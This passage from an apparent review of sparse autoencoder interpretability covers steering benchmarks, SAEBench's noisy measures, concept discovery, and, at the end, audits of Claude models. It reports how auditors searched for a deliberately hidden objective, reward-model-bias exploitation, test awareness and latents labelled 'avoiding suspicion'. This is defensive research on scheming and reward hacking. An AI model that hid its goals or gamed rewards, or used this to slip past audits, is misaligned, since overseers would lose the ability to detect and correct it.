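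Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that better labels make latents much better at steering. They took their labels from the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They matched a tag to a latent if posts with that tag activated the latent much more often than other posts did. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the 11 sites, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents scored close to the LoRA result from AxBench. Steering with randomly chosen Neuronpedia labels still did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had found.

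According to the paper's subtitle, autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines", but prompting still did better. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on those concepts, probably because the tags are simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

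The two studies are compatible because they chose latents differently. Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from a dictionary's existing labels, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the strongest matches between latents and tags. Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that some latents in a dictionary steer well and have accurate labels, but not how likely a particular concept is to have such a latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for steering a model's output language in which directions computed from ordinary activations scored 84.5 and those computed from latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the dictionary may not account for the whole gap.

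### Whether the benchmarks are reliable

Researchers usually compare dictionaries using SAEBench. In May 2026, Chanin reported that two of its measures, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, shouldn't be used. In Spurious Correlation Removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as examples in which all doctors are male. They then remove the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. In Targeted Probe Perturbation, they remove the latents that matter most for recognising one category and check whether this harms recognition of that category more than recognition of other categories.

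With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as the dictionaries trained for longer, as if training made them worse. Perturbation scores also varied widely between runs on the same dictionary. With 50 latents removed, the average score was 0.094, and two dictionaries tested once each would have to score at least 0.083 apart for the difference to be reliable.

The most reliable measure was the one based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, where a score difference of 0.008 is enough to tell two dictionaries apart. It separated very different dictionaries well, but when Chanin compared variants of a single design, the measures ranked them almost independently of each other.

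These findings do little to weaken the negative results on autoencoders. None of the comparisons with probes, prompting or fine-tuning used the two faulty measures, and the largest gaps, such as the one between 0.695 and 0.942 in AxBench, are far bigger than the noise in a good measure. The findings do weaken the evidence that newer designs are solving the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement that was not statistically significant. With measures this noisy, researchers could easily miss a real improvement or see one that isn't there.

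### Discovering unknown concepts

The detection and steering tests all start with a concept the researcher has chosen. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are much better suited to discovering concepts nobody has specified. A probe needs examples of a concept before it can detect it, but a dictionary offers thousands of candidate concepts at once, and the researcher can select those relevant to a question.

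Their main example is a method by Movva and colleagues (2025) for finding out what makes people click on news headlines. It trains an autoencoder on embeddings of the headlines, selects latents that predict clicks, and labels them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as prompting a language model, and people rated them as more helpful.

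Researchers can use a dictionary with faulty latents for discovery because they can check the results without it. To test a hypothesis about which headlines get clicks, they can have a language model mark every headline that fits it and count the clicks. A bad label produces a hypothesis that fails this test, and a missing concept means one fewer hypothesis to test. The method still can't show that nothing else affects clicks.

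Jiang and colleagues used the same approach to compare the behaviour of language models. They ran the models' answers through Llama 3.3 70B, recorded which latents were active in each answer, and looked for latents that were active more often in one model's answers. This suggested that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. A separate language model then checked the answers and found a difference of 20 percentage points. Using language models for the whole comparison cost two to eight times as much, partly because they had to reread the answers for each new comparison.

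The method also found a flaw in training data. The open model Tulu 3 had been trained on examples that paired specially formatted maths prompts with the phrase "I hope it is correct", and it used the phrase whenever a prompt had that format. In a controlled test, Jiang and colleagues added 10 texts with artificial patterns, such as Croatian text full of emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The latents revealed the patterns, while a language model that read all the texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

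Latents don't always have an advantage even in discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed through a latent that many sentences in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were mislabelled. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. But an ordinary probe revealed the same problem.

Marks expects only about 35% of interpretability's value to come from finding unanticipated problems, and more to come from cases where researchers know what worries them but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, a model might give the answer it believes to be correct, or the answer it expects a person to consider correct. If these answers are the same throughout the available data, no probe can learn to tell the two processes apart, but someone who understands the relevant latents might be able to. This would also depend heavily on coverage and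 labels, because the researcher has no examples with which to find the right latents. Another participant in the discussion doubts that researchers would lack such examples in practice if they put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

### Audits of Claude models

Audits look for known dangers and try to discover unknown ones. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without telling them the objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and analysis of the training data. Marks later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to autoencoders in this exercise.

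Anthropic has since examined the internals of commercial models before releasing them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal representations related to the model's awareness of being tested and measured how its behaviour changed. With Claude Opus 4.6, it experimented with using autoencoder latents to investigate the model's behaviour, and natural language autoencoders also contributed to the audit.

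The 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview used an autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods. The auditors used gradients to find the latents that most influenced a given behaviour. The labels included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

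If a latent labelled "avoiding suspicion" is active while a model edits a file, and suppressing it changes what the model does, auditors have found something worth investigating. They learn much less from finding no such latent active. For example, in Anthropic's test with a model trained to exploit reward models' biases, the agents found no latent for reward-model bias. An auditor who took this as evidence that the model had not learned to exploit these biases would have been wrong.
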